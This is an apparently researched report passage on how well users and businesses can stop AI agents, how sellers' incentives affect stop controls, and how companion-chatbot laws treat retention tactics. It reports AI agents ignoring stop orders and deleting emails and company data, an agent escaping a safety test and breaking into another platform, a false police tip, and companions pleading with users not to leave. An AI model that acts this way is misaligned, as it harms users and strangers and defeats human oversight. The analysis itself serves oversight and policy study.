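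Zhu and Wang similarly concluded that the block has to be at the service that would carry out the action. In their small simulation, an already scheduled action still went through after they cancelled the job or withdrew its permission. When they also put a block at the service, it refused the action. Their system then reports that the work has ended, that some of it is still live, or that the evidence is incomplete. The last report would be useful to Ruth, because a button that changes to "Stopped" may mean only that a request was sent.

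### What do companies say about their stop controls?

The best survey of commercial products is the AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026. They read public documents and, where they could, opened accounts and looked at the controls. They didn't test how the agents behaved.

Twenty agents have a documented pause or stop. Four have no documented stop, and all four work autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Another six fit neither description, perhaps because they wait for the user often enough that a separate stop matters less.

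A company with a dozen agents answering customers might hesitate to stop one that is misbehaving if its platform can only stop them all at once. MuleSoft advertises its kill switch as a solution because it can apply to a single request, session or agent, or to a whole customer account.

Two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the one from Browser Use, gave users no real way to intervene during a task. Both have a documented way to stop, unlike the four agents that lack one, so a user may be able to abandon a task but not correct it halfway. That would not suit Ruth, who wants the invitations to go out with the right date.

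The index uses "None found" when the researchers found no information and "None" when they had confirmed that a feature didn't exist. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so an agent marked "None found" could easily have a stop button. A documented control may also do less than readers assume. According to the entry for Anthropic's Claude Code, users can pause or stop it at any time, but without testing, the researchers couldn't know what happens to a command already in progress.

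The results also describe products as of 31 December 2025, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, and any of the four companies may have added a control since. At least two of the 30 products have changed a good deal. OpenAI has retired ChatGPT agent and replaced it with ChatGPT Work, and ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, has introduced two kinds of kill switch.

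### ChatGPT, Cursor and ServiceNow compared

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it promised that users could "easily interrupt, take over the browser, or stop tasks at any point" (OpenAI's launch announcement). Its current guide to scheduled tasks explains how to pause or delete a task, but not what happens to a run that has already started. According to the guide, an action that sends a message or changes outside data may need approval, in which case the task waits. If Ruth's invitations needed approval, she could catch the wrong date before the first one went out.

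According to the guide, people can stop a task from the "Scheduled" page or the task's own panel. Asking ChatGPT to stop may not be enough. In *Can't stop task on ChatGPT 4o with scheduled Tasks*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from when an older model was in use, a user reported spending weeks asking it to end a daily share-price update, and others had the same problem. OpenAI may have fixed this since, but a button that acts directly on the schedule is safer than a request that a model has to interpret.

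Cursor, an agent that writes and edits software, has a stop button that ends its current turn. A user complained on the company's forum that it kept changing files and saved code to the project's permanent record after being told to stop. A reply in *Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped* distinguishes ending a turn from stopping a command that is already running. It recommends requiring the agent to ask before every command, turning on protection against file deletion, and restoring changed files from saved checkpoints. Programmers can often recover this way because their tools keep old versions of files, but email has no equivalent.

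ServiceNow's documentation describes a narrower control than the "kill switch" its chief executive, Bill McDermott, presented in May 2026. According to Fortune (2026), that switch could pause, redirect or stop any agent anywhere in a business.

ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents*, updated in June, describes a feature that detects agents that run repeatedly on the same records. By default, the feature only sends warnings. It sends the first by email once at least 25 records have each triggered the same agent five times in a day, a total of at least 125 runs, and sends stronger warnings on the second and third days if the pattern continues. It turns agents off only if the customer chooses a stricter mode, and even then it waits until the third day, after at least 375 runs. Each run can add to the customer's bill, so the default lets charges continue, but it also avoids shutting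 down a busy agent that is working properly.

A later release comes closer to what McDermott described. ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* say that customers can deactivate and reinstate agents running on ServiceNow, on Amazon's Bedrock services and, with limited support, on Google's Vertex AI. Customers can also revoke an agent's session credentials through Okta, a company that manages logins. These controls are useful together because they cover both the agent and its access. But the notes don't list agents on Microsoft's cloud, so the controls don't yet cover "any agent, anywhere".

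### Stops that failed or came too late

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to ask before acting, but it began deleting messages without asking. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued until she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and stopped it there, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

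Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well. She suspects that her real inbox was so large that the agent had to summarise its earlier instructions, and that the summary left out the order to ask first. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) repeats her explanation, which nobody seems to have confirmed.

Whatever the cause, both of Yue's safeguards were written instructions that the model had to read and follow. Ending the program on the Mac mini worked because it didn't depend on the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning for this reason. It also warns of agents that resist shutdown to protect their goals. That is a different problem from a product without a working stop control, and nothing in Yue's account suggests that OpenClaw was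 trying to stay on.

OpenClaw is free software that Yue ran on her own computer, so a company's wish to keep her using it doesn't explain the failure. Running it herself also meant that, as a last resort, she could go to the computer and stop it. Ruth can't do that when her agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so she has to rely on the controls OpenAI gives her. Companies can also be slow to stop their own agents. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports on an OpenAI agent that had reached the internet from a training environment.

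Jeremy Crane, who runs a company that used the AI agent Cursor, was watching when the agent deleted his company's data before he could stop it, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had broken its own rules against destructive commands. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation of a mistake without any record of what led to it. Since Crane was already watching, a faster stop button would probably not have saved the data. He needed software that would refuse the deletion until he approved it, or a backup that the agent couldn't reach.

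## Will the market weaken or strengthen stop controls on AI agents?

Sellers of AI agents could require permission before every deletion, as Crane needed, but the requests would annoy many customers. How well an agent stops therefore depends partly on how much its seller earns when it keeps working and loses when it goes wrong. The history of subscriptions suggests a pessimistic argument with four premises.

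1. The seller earns more when the agent keeps working.
2. A better stop control would reduce the amount of work the agent does.
3. The seller decides how good the control is.
4. Customers can't judge the control before they buy, or won't leave if it turns out to be bad.

If all four are true, sellers have a reason to leave stop controls weak. No study seems to compare stop controls on agents with different kinds of pricing, so sellers' motives can only be inferred from how they charge and what they have said.

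### Does a running agent earn the seller money?

A seller loses much less money when a user stops a task than when she cancels her subscription. Cancelling ends all her future payments, but a user who stops a job halfway is normally still a customer the next day.

A company that charges a flat monthly fee saves money on computing when a job stops, which may be why OpenAI sometimes pauses inactive scheduled tasks on its own.

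Usage-based billing reverses this incentive, at least in the short term. Suppose Ruth's agent gets stuck and runs for ten hours overnight at $6 an hour. The seller charges her $60 and keeps $30 after costs. But suppose it would otherwise expect to earn $1,000 from her before she leaves. It then loses money overall if the bill raises her chance of quitting by more than three percentage points, which a surprise $60 charge could easily do. A company that collects an unwanted subscription payment takes less of a risk, because the customer has often lost interest already.

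Small charges are more worrying. A forgotten daily task that costs ten cents a run adds only $3 to a monthly bill. If Ruth were as inattentive as the average subscriber in the card data, she would pay about $14 before stopping it, and might never be annoyed enough to leave. The first premise is therefore most plausible for cheap, repeated tasks that nobody checks.

### Does a good stop control mean less work?

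Sellers advertise how much their agents can do alone, and permission requests can make an agent look less able. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* criticises benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, for concentrating on how accurately agents complete tasks by themselves. Suppose two agents can each complete 100 tasks, but one asks for permission before the ten riskiest. If nobody answers, it scores 90 and the other scores 100, so its developer could close the gap by removing the requests.

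The essay argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, so a developer can make an agent more capable without letting it do more unsupervised. Benchmarks like this one discourage developers from limiting autonomy in that way. But they give developers no reason to remove a stop button, because the button doesn't affect the score unless somebody presses it.

A reliable stop button could lead people to give an agent more work. The best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can choose to approve everything automatically.

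| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with everything approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it next stops. In the comparison of automatic approval rates, newer users had completed fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users about 750. In the comparison of interruption rates, newer users had completed around ten sessions.

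Anthropic thinks people at first check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt the agent, but later let it run and step in when it goes wrong. In about a third of interruptions, users were correcting Claude Code or giving it missing technical details, and in 17% it was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who interrupt to correct an agent presumably set it going again, so the seller loses little or no business from many stops.

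The figures have other possible explanations. The study's data on experience covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before publication in February averaged about five a day. People who had a bad experience may have quit long before reaching that many. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs that need more correction. And an interruption doesn't show that the agent stopped in time.

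The study's figures for agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models are less reassuring. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step gets less practical as a task gets longer, so people may be supervising agents least closely on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A fall in interventions can therefore mean that an agent needs less correction, and doesn't by itself show that it has become harder to stop.

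### Why fewer prompts can be good design

Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Most requests may be sensible, or people may be clicking "yes" without reading them. A company could find out by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that any attentive user would refuse. If most users approved it, that would suggest the prompts give very little protection.

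Agents could protect users better by asking for approval less often. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and its user spends five seconds reviewing each one, approving them all takes 83 minutes. If the agent asks only about the eight irreversible actions, she can spend 30 seconds examining each and finish in four minutes. She is also less likely to approve them out of habit.

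The agent's software has to recognise those eight actions in advance, which can be hard. Deleting a file, for example, is permanent only if no backup exists. Almost half the actions in the sample are also from software development, where mistakes are easier to undo than in email. An agent that handles a company's email would probably need to ask more often.

Some companies have another AI system check the actions instead. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a software developer's guide, gives the example of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which can pass final approval to a separate reviewer agent. Claude Code has an "auto mode" with a similar purpose. The developer Simon Willison thinks auto mode is better than constantly asking people, because "confirmation fatigue is real". But he points out that it would not have prevented the agent's action in 11% of the cases he discusses. He worries more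 about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

When an agent prompts users less often, they depend more on being able to stop it, and they may not be watching when it needs stopping. Half of Claude Code's turns end within about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to react. By early January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes about three months earlier. Someone who starts a job that long may well leave it unattended, and a stop button would not help her unless the agent also alerted her to trouble or waited before doing anything irreversible.

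Anthropic argues against laws that require people to approve every action, because the extra friction wouldn't necessarily make agents safer. It has a commercial interest in this view, since customers dislike the prompts, but the arithmetic supports it. A seller that removes routine prompts but keeps the ones before irreversible actions is probably responding to users' fatigue with prompts, while one that removes both is more likely trying to make its agent look capable.

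### Who pays, and who is harmed?

Buyers have the strongest reason to demand a good stop control when they would suffer the damage themselves.

| What goes wrong | Who pays for the agent | Who is harmed | Likely pressure for a better stop control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stuck task runs up Ruth's bill | Ruth | Ruth | Strong, if she notices the charge |
| An employee's agent deletes company files | The employer | The employer | Strong |
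| Ruth's agent emails clients the wrong date | Ruth | Ruth and her clients | Moderate, because the clients complain to her |
| An agent breaks into a stranger's computer system | The agent's owner | The stranger | Weak without publicity or legal liability |

These ratings are inferences from who bears the loss. In the second case, the employer pays for the agent but an employee uses it, and the two may want different things. An employee with a deadline may approve everything automatically because the prompts slow her down, while her employer would rather keep them. A seller has a reason to let managers restrict automatic approval if it wants the employer's business, but also a reason to make automatic approval easy so that employees recommend its agent.

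When an agent can harm people other than its buyer, even a careful buyer may choose too little protection. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $10,000 of damage, and a stop control that would prevent it costs $50 a year. The control is worth buying because it prevents an expected $100 of damage a year. But if the damage would fall on other people and the buyer expects to pay only a tenth of it, the control saves the buyer an expected $10 a year, less than its price. The buyer would have to expect to pay at least half the damage for the control to be worth buying.

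AI agents have already affected people who had no button to stop them. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) mentions an Anthropic model that submitted a false tip in a police homicide case. The police could ignore or investigate the tip, but they couldn't switch off the agent. If they weren't Anthropic's customers, they also couldn't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere.

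### Can buyers insist on control?

Large businesses can test an agent before they buy it, write requirements into the contract and put their own software between the agent and their data. The third premise, that the seller decides how good the control is, therefore applies much less to them than to Ruth. ServiceNow and MuleSoft presumably advertise kill switches because they expect business customers to want them.

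Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, encouraged such customers in October 2026 by writing on X that an authorised person should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. He said companies should assume that any advanced model they use could be compromised, and should limit what it can reach and do with controls that sit outside the model. In his view, assurances from the model's developer don't relieve them of this responsibility.

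Summer Yue's experience with OpenClaw suggests that Nadella's advice is sound. It also suits Microsoft, which sells businesses software for building agents and would benefit if customers saw the model as replaceable. But his recommendation doesn't by itself add a stop button to any Microsoft product.

Consumers usually learn how well a stop control works when they need it, much as they learn how a cancellation process works when they try to leave. They can't easily find out beforehand. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index of agents, and buyers can't choose an agent for protections they don't know about.

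It is also hard to say how many businesses could stop their agents in practice. Surveys tend to come from companies that sell control software, which benefit from alarming results. An independent researcher could ask a random sample of businesses to stop an agent during a drill and record when it last acted. That would be more informative than asking managers whether they have a kill switch.

### When stopping becomes too expensive

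A business may have an excellent stop control but be afraid to use it because stopping the agent would lose sales. Suppose a shop's agent answers 500 customers a day, and the shop has kept only enough staff to answer 100. If the shop stops the agent for a day, 400 customers get no answer. If it loses $10 in sales on each of them, it loses $4,000 that day.

Suppose the manager sees signs of a fault. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it is real, and that a real fault would cost the shop $15,000 that day. The expected loss is $3,000, which is less than the cost of stopping the agent, so she leaves it running. If the shop had kept enough staff to answer 300 customers, a stop would cost $2,000 and she would press the button. The stop control is the same in both cases, but stopping costs more when the shop has cut more staff.

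This pressure will probably grow as people give agents more of their work. Claude Code's users already spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. A company whose programmers have used an agent for half their working week would find a sudden stop disruptive, although the figure doesn't show that users couldn't manage without it. The seller benefits even if it doesn't obstruct anyone, because a customer who can't do without the agent for a day is unlikely to replace it.

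### What have companies promised?

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models in September 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown. It would also count any violation as a failure, which should discourage a model from breaking the rules to finish a task. Microsoft invited comments for six weeks and then planned to use the code in training. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

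A model that accepts shutdown is useful, but someone still has to give the order and the surrounding software has to carry it out. The code also covers only Microsoft's in-house models, while nearly all the agents Staufer and colleagues studied relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

OpenAI made its promise after disclosing in July that its agents had escaped a safety test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Greg Casar, Doris Matsui and other House Democrats wrote to the company in August to ask about its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was building an automated way to shut down AI systems, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

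In the letter, which Reuters had seen, OpenAI said it would monitor more closely which tools its systems used and what steps they took, according to *解决模型失控 OpenAI称正开发AI系统自动终止功能* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It also said it had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. Casar criticised OpenAI for not giving the lawmakers its records of the break-in. Without those records, outsiders can't easily judge whether an automatic shutdown would have acted in time.

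These promises give control to different people. A shutdown system that OpenAI runs could protect strangers from an agent whose user is asleep or malicious, which a user's stop button can't do. But it probably wouldn't help Ruth, because 200 polite invitations with the wrong date don't look like an attack.

| Who holds the control | Example | Could it stop Ruth's invitations? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | OpenAI's planned automatic shutdown | Only if OpenAI's system recognised a problem |
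| The business using the agent | Nadella's "emergency brake" | Yes, if Ruth or a colleague had authority to use it |
| The individual user | A stop button | Yes, for emails the agent hadn't yet handed over |

A provider can also withdraw a safeguard that it controls. In October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to keep OpenAI's "model pause" in place until independent oversight exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026). They presumably asked because OpenAI could end the pause when it chose. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, described in TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026), would give the US government that kind of power, but it wouldn't give users a better stop button.

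OpenAI described its shutdown plans to lawmakers after a break-in that harmed another company. The timing suggests that publicity and political pressure can strengthen a provider's controls even when customers have little reason to ask for them. This evidence is weak, because OpenAI may have planned the work anyway.

### How far does the comparison with subscriptions hold?

The comparison with subscription traps is poor for a business that watches its bill, tests its agents and can buy from someone else, because the seller gains little from a runaway task and could lose a large contract. The comparison is much better for a consumer's forgotten scheduled task, especially if the seller charges for each run. Harm to strangers is a different problem, because they may never have been customers.

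Sellers will probably improve the controls for stopping a task sooner than the controls for leaving the product. This is an inference from how each control affects revenue. A business that trusts it can stop an agent may give it more work, which makes the agent harder to replace. Helping that business move its instructions, schedules and permissions to a competitor would mostly cost the seller money. If sellers start offering such transfers without a law or a large customer forcing them to, the inference is probably wrong.

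## Which laws protect exit from AI companions and agents?

Few laws deal directly with leaving an AI product. Most American laws on AI companions require companies to remind users that they are talking to software. The newest ones also restrict replies that discourage people from leaving, but mainly when the user is a child. In Europe, the AI Act will require a way to halt some AI systems, but only the organisation using the system will get that control. An adult who wants to leave a companion app or stop a personal agent has to rely mostly on general consumer and privacy law.

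### Taking a break

California's first companion law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has applied since January 2026. At least every three hours during a continuous chat, a company must remind any user it knows is under 18 that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

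The law doesn't cover how a companion responds when a user says goodbye, or how users cancel a subscription or delete an account. A child who chats for two hours every evening would never see the reminder, even if the companion pleaded with her to stay each time she left. The duty to show the reminder also depends on the company knowing her age. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that this standard makes it easier for companies to claim they don't know which users are minors.

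An earlier draft would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or from "encouraging increased engagement", according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill, and the final law does not include this requirement.

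New York's law covers adults as well. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) requires companions to have a procedure for detecting suicidal users and directing them to help, and a neighbouring section requires regular reminders that the companion is not human. Neither duty makes it easier for users to leave. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

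About a dozen states had AI companion laws by mid-2026, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares how often they require reminders.

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No regular reminder | Every three hours |

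Some of these laws are not yet in force, including Idaho's and Nebraska's, which take effect in July 2027. A reminder interrupts a conversation that has no natural end, but most reminders only tell users that they are talking to AI, which nearly all of them already know. Users can also carry on chatting straight afterwards.

California may go six months without requiring companies to remind children to take breaks. A second law, SB 1119, replaces the existing reminder requirement with stronger protections for children. Those protections start on 1 July 2027, but the law sets no delayed date for removing the old requirement, so the removal seems to take effect on 1 January 2027.

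### Ending a conversation

Washington and Oregon were among the first states to restrict how AI companions hold on to users. Both passed their laws in March 2026, effective 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains that both laws restrict "manipulative engagement techniques", which California's 2025 law does not.

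In Washington, the restriction protects minors. It covers practices such as prompting a child to come back for more support or praising the child excessively, according to the National Law Review. A violation is an unfair practice under the state's consumer law, so users can sue. In Oregon, users can claim $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

The Washington State Legislature's *5984 S.E*, the Senate version of the state's bill, listed as a manipulative engagement technique simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete her account. Washington enacted the House version, whose wording may differ, but a companion that claims to feel abandoned would be an obvious example of such a technique. An Illinois General Assembly bill with almost the same wording failed.

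Such restrictions were still unusual in mid-2026. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker by the consumer group Public Citizen, listed 11 state bills enacted in 2026 by 23 June. It classified only Washington's as protecting minors from manipulative features generally, and Georgia's as covering some of them. A Tennessee law instead makes it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. The tracker puts Oregon's law in a weaker category than Morgan Lewis' description suggests, so the count depends on how one reads each law.

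California and New York then passed broader laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on 10 September. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent an AI companion from "discouraging the child from taking breaks or suggesting the child needs to return frequently". They must also try to prevent it from claiming to have emotions or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

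The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits 12 kinds of "unsafe" chatbot feature for minors, including flattery, "emotional appeals" and any suggestion that the chatbot is alive or has a personal relationship with the user. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm it trained on that data.

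Neither law mentions goodbyes, so how they apply to replies that try to keep a user from leaving depends on interpretation. The table shows how their wording might apply to the five replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested, assuming the user is a child.

| Reply to the goodbye | California, from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| "I exist solely for you" | Probably covered, as discouraging a break | Covered, as implying a personal relationship |
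| Grabs the user's arm | Probably covered, for the same reason | Covered, as suggesting the chatbot is alive |
| Complains of getting no answer | Probably covered | Probably covered, as an emotional appeal |
| "You're leaving already?" | Probably covered | Unclear |
| Has "one more thing" to say | Unclear | Unclear, unless it also pretends to be human |

The curiosity hook is the most effective of the five but fits the wording least well, so a company could keep using it and reasonably argue that it complied. New York's attorney general could partly close this gap, because the law allows regulations that add other features simulating a relationship. California's prosecutors would have to persuade a court that tempting a child to stay counts as discouraging a break.

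### Are these laws too broad?

New York's law applies to any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, not only to companion apps. It exempts a research or productivity tool only if the tool can't respond on other subjects. ChatGPT can discuss almost anything, so it seems to be covered when a minor uses it.

The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objects that the definitions are overbroad and would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The objection to overbreadth has some force, because the law prohibits outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions", even if the user asks for them. If a 17-year-old asks which paragraph of her essay is best, an assistant that answers "I prefer the second" might break the law. The objection is much weaker against the ban on emotional appeals, since an assistant can help with homework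 without pleading with the user to stay.

Companies would choose whether to ban minors entirely, but a law that is expensive to comply with could push them towards a ban. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing a stricter Californian bill in 2025, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (California State Assembly, 2025). The bill would have kept children from using companions that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, and he warned in his veto message that this could unintentionally lead to a complete ban on use by minors. SB 1119 avoids some of this problem by requiring reasonable measures, so one bad reply doesn't automatically break the law. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported SB 1119.

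Companies could also challenge these laws as limits on free speech. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors because games are protected speech. It is less certain that a chatbot's replies have the same protection. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at an early stage of a case about a boy who died after using Character.AI, that the chatbot's output was speech. A rule against chatbots expressing opinions seems more vulnerable than a requirement to provide a working exit, because the rule applies directly to what the chatbot says.

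### What protects adults?

Some protections meant for children may also reach adults. In California, a company can either check users' ages or apply most of the protections to everyone. New York prohibits the unsafe features unless the company has established by an approved method that the user isn't a minor. An adult might therefore get a companion that lets her leave without arguing if she refuses an age check, and one that presses her more to stay if she passes it.

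According to Public Citizen, Virginia's legislature has held over until 2027 a bill to limit emotional dependence on chatbots among users of all ages. The usual objection to such laws is that adults should be free to choose the companion they want. A law against simulated jealousy, for instance, would take away the possessive characters that some users choose.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a rule that avoids much of this problem. Its draft measures on human-like AI services required services offering emotional companionship to provide a convenient way to leave and not to obstruct users from leaving. If a user asked to leave by button or keyword, the service had to stop promptly. The draft also required a pop-up suggesting a pause after two hours of continuous use.

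A jealous character could comply with that rule by staying jealous until the user said she was leaving, then letting her go. The rule would also cover a curiosity hook, because it depends on what the user has asked for, not on which emotion the reply appeals to. But software can misread a keyword, such as when a user says she wants to leave her husband. The rule would also need an exception for checking on users who may be suicidal.

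The EU's AI Act protects adults from some manipulation. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

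Most clinging replies probably don't meet the last condition, because a minute or two of extra chat is hardly significant harm. A regulator would have a better case if a company knew that its companion kept a vulnerable user talking through the night for months, but the regulator would have to connect the harm to the technique. The act separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't listed, though a regulator might argue that extreme isolation is a social situation.

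The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could set a lower threshold. The European Commission's 2025 consultation on it covered addictive design, difficult cancellations, automatic renewals and the use of chatbots in customer service. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments then have to agree on a text, so the act is unlikely to help anyone leave an AI companion soon. It could also fail to address the problem if its chatbot rules cover only customer service.

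### Turning features off and deleting an account

The most concrete protections in California's SB 1119 are its default settings. From July 2027, companions for children must have push notifications and long-term memory switched off by default, with some flexibility on memory for users aged 16 and 17. The defaults must also end sessions after an hour and limit a child to two hours a day with any one company's companions. Only a parent who has linked an account can change these settings.

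The session limit should work better than a reminder, because the child doesn't have to resist anything the companion says. But like Meta's limits for teenagers, it doesn't stop her from moving to a competitor's app. Turning memory off may also weaken her attachment, since the companion can't refer to what she said last month, but some children will lose a feature they find useful.

By 2028, and every two years after that, companies must also test whether children and parents can find and use the safety controls. This is a better standard than counting clicks, because people can fail to find a control that is only one click away. But the testing covers only the safety features, and the ban on dark patterns covers only the controls and features the law requires. SB 1119 would therefore stop a company from hiding the notification switch but not the cancel button.

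Enforcement could be weak against small companies. Independent audits start in 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including many that make companion apps, are exempt until 2032. Families can sue only for actual harm, and a financial loss must exceed $1,000 per child. At $20 a month, unwanted payments would take more than four years to reach that amount.

SB 1119 makes leaving harder in one situation. If a company has warned a parent about an imminent risk of self-harm, or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of the chats, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and can't delete her account during that time. Families may need the records as evidence, but the rule also stops a teenager from erasing conversations she wants to forget. The company could presumably still block new chats and stop charging her while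 it keeps the account.

Californians have a clearer right to delete social media accounts. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes a separate law, in force since January 2026, that requires certain platforms to offer a clear way to delete an account and prohibits dark patterns that make deletion harder. The law probably doesn't cover companion apps that aren't also social networks.

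European privacy law covers more products. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If Ruth lived in the EU and agreed with one tap to let her companion use her health information, she should be able to withdraw consent about as easily. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rule doesn't help when a company has another legal reason for using her data, such as needing it to provide the service she signed up for.

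### What if a companion answers "cancel my subscription" with a plea?

Suppose Ruth types "cancel my subscription" to her AI companion. It replies that it would miss her and asks her to stay one more week. She gives up, and the company charges her again.

In the United States, Ruth would first have to show that the company made cancelling too hard. Federal law requires a simple way to stop recurring charges, but it doesn't require every character in an app to process cancellations. If the settings page has an obvious cancel button, the company can argue that she used the wrong channel. That argument is much weaker if the button is hard to find, or if the companion says it is processing her request but doesn't.

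New York City's rule might give her a better case if the companion sold her the subscription during a chat. She could argue that the chat was a sign-up channel, so the company has to accept cancellations there too. The city allows retention offers within limits. A single plea with a cancellation link might count as one, but a series of pleas without a link should not.

The FTC could also treat the plea as deceptive or unfair. A companion that says it will suffer is making a false claim, which may affect Ruth's decision. But the company would reply that she knows the companion is software, and a claim that no reasonable customer believes is hard to call deceptive. Unfairness may fit better because it concerns substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid, and people can feel guilty about leaving a chatbot without believing it has feelings. The FTC would still have to explain why Ruth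 couldn't reasonably avoid the charge by opening the settings.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits aggressive commercial practices, and one sign of aggression is a trader putting "onerous or disproportionate" barriers in the way of ending a contract. The directive also bans traders from telling a consumer that their job or livelihood will be in danger if she doesn't buy. An AI companion that warns it will disappear unless a user keeps paying makes a similar appeal. The ban wouldn't apply, because a chatbot has no livelihood and the user is cancelling rather than buying, but it shows that EU law already treats some appeals to pity as unfair.

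If Ruth were 15, newer American laws would help. Washington's law, as quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, restricts asking minors for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", and California's SB 1119 uses the same phrase. A plea to keep subscribing could count as such a request, although a company might say it was only telling her truthfully which features she would lose.

Unlike someone who abandons a cancellation page, Ruth would have a written record of her request. It is in the chat history, in her own words and presumably dated, so the company could hardly deny that she had asked.

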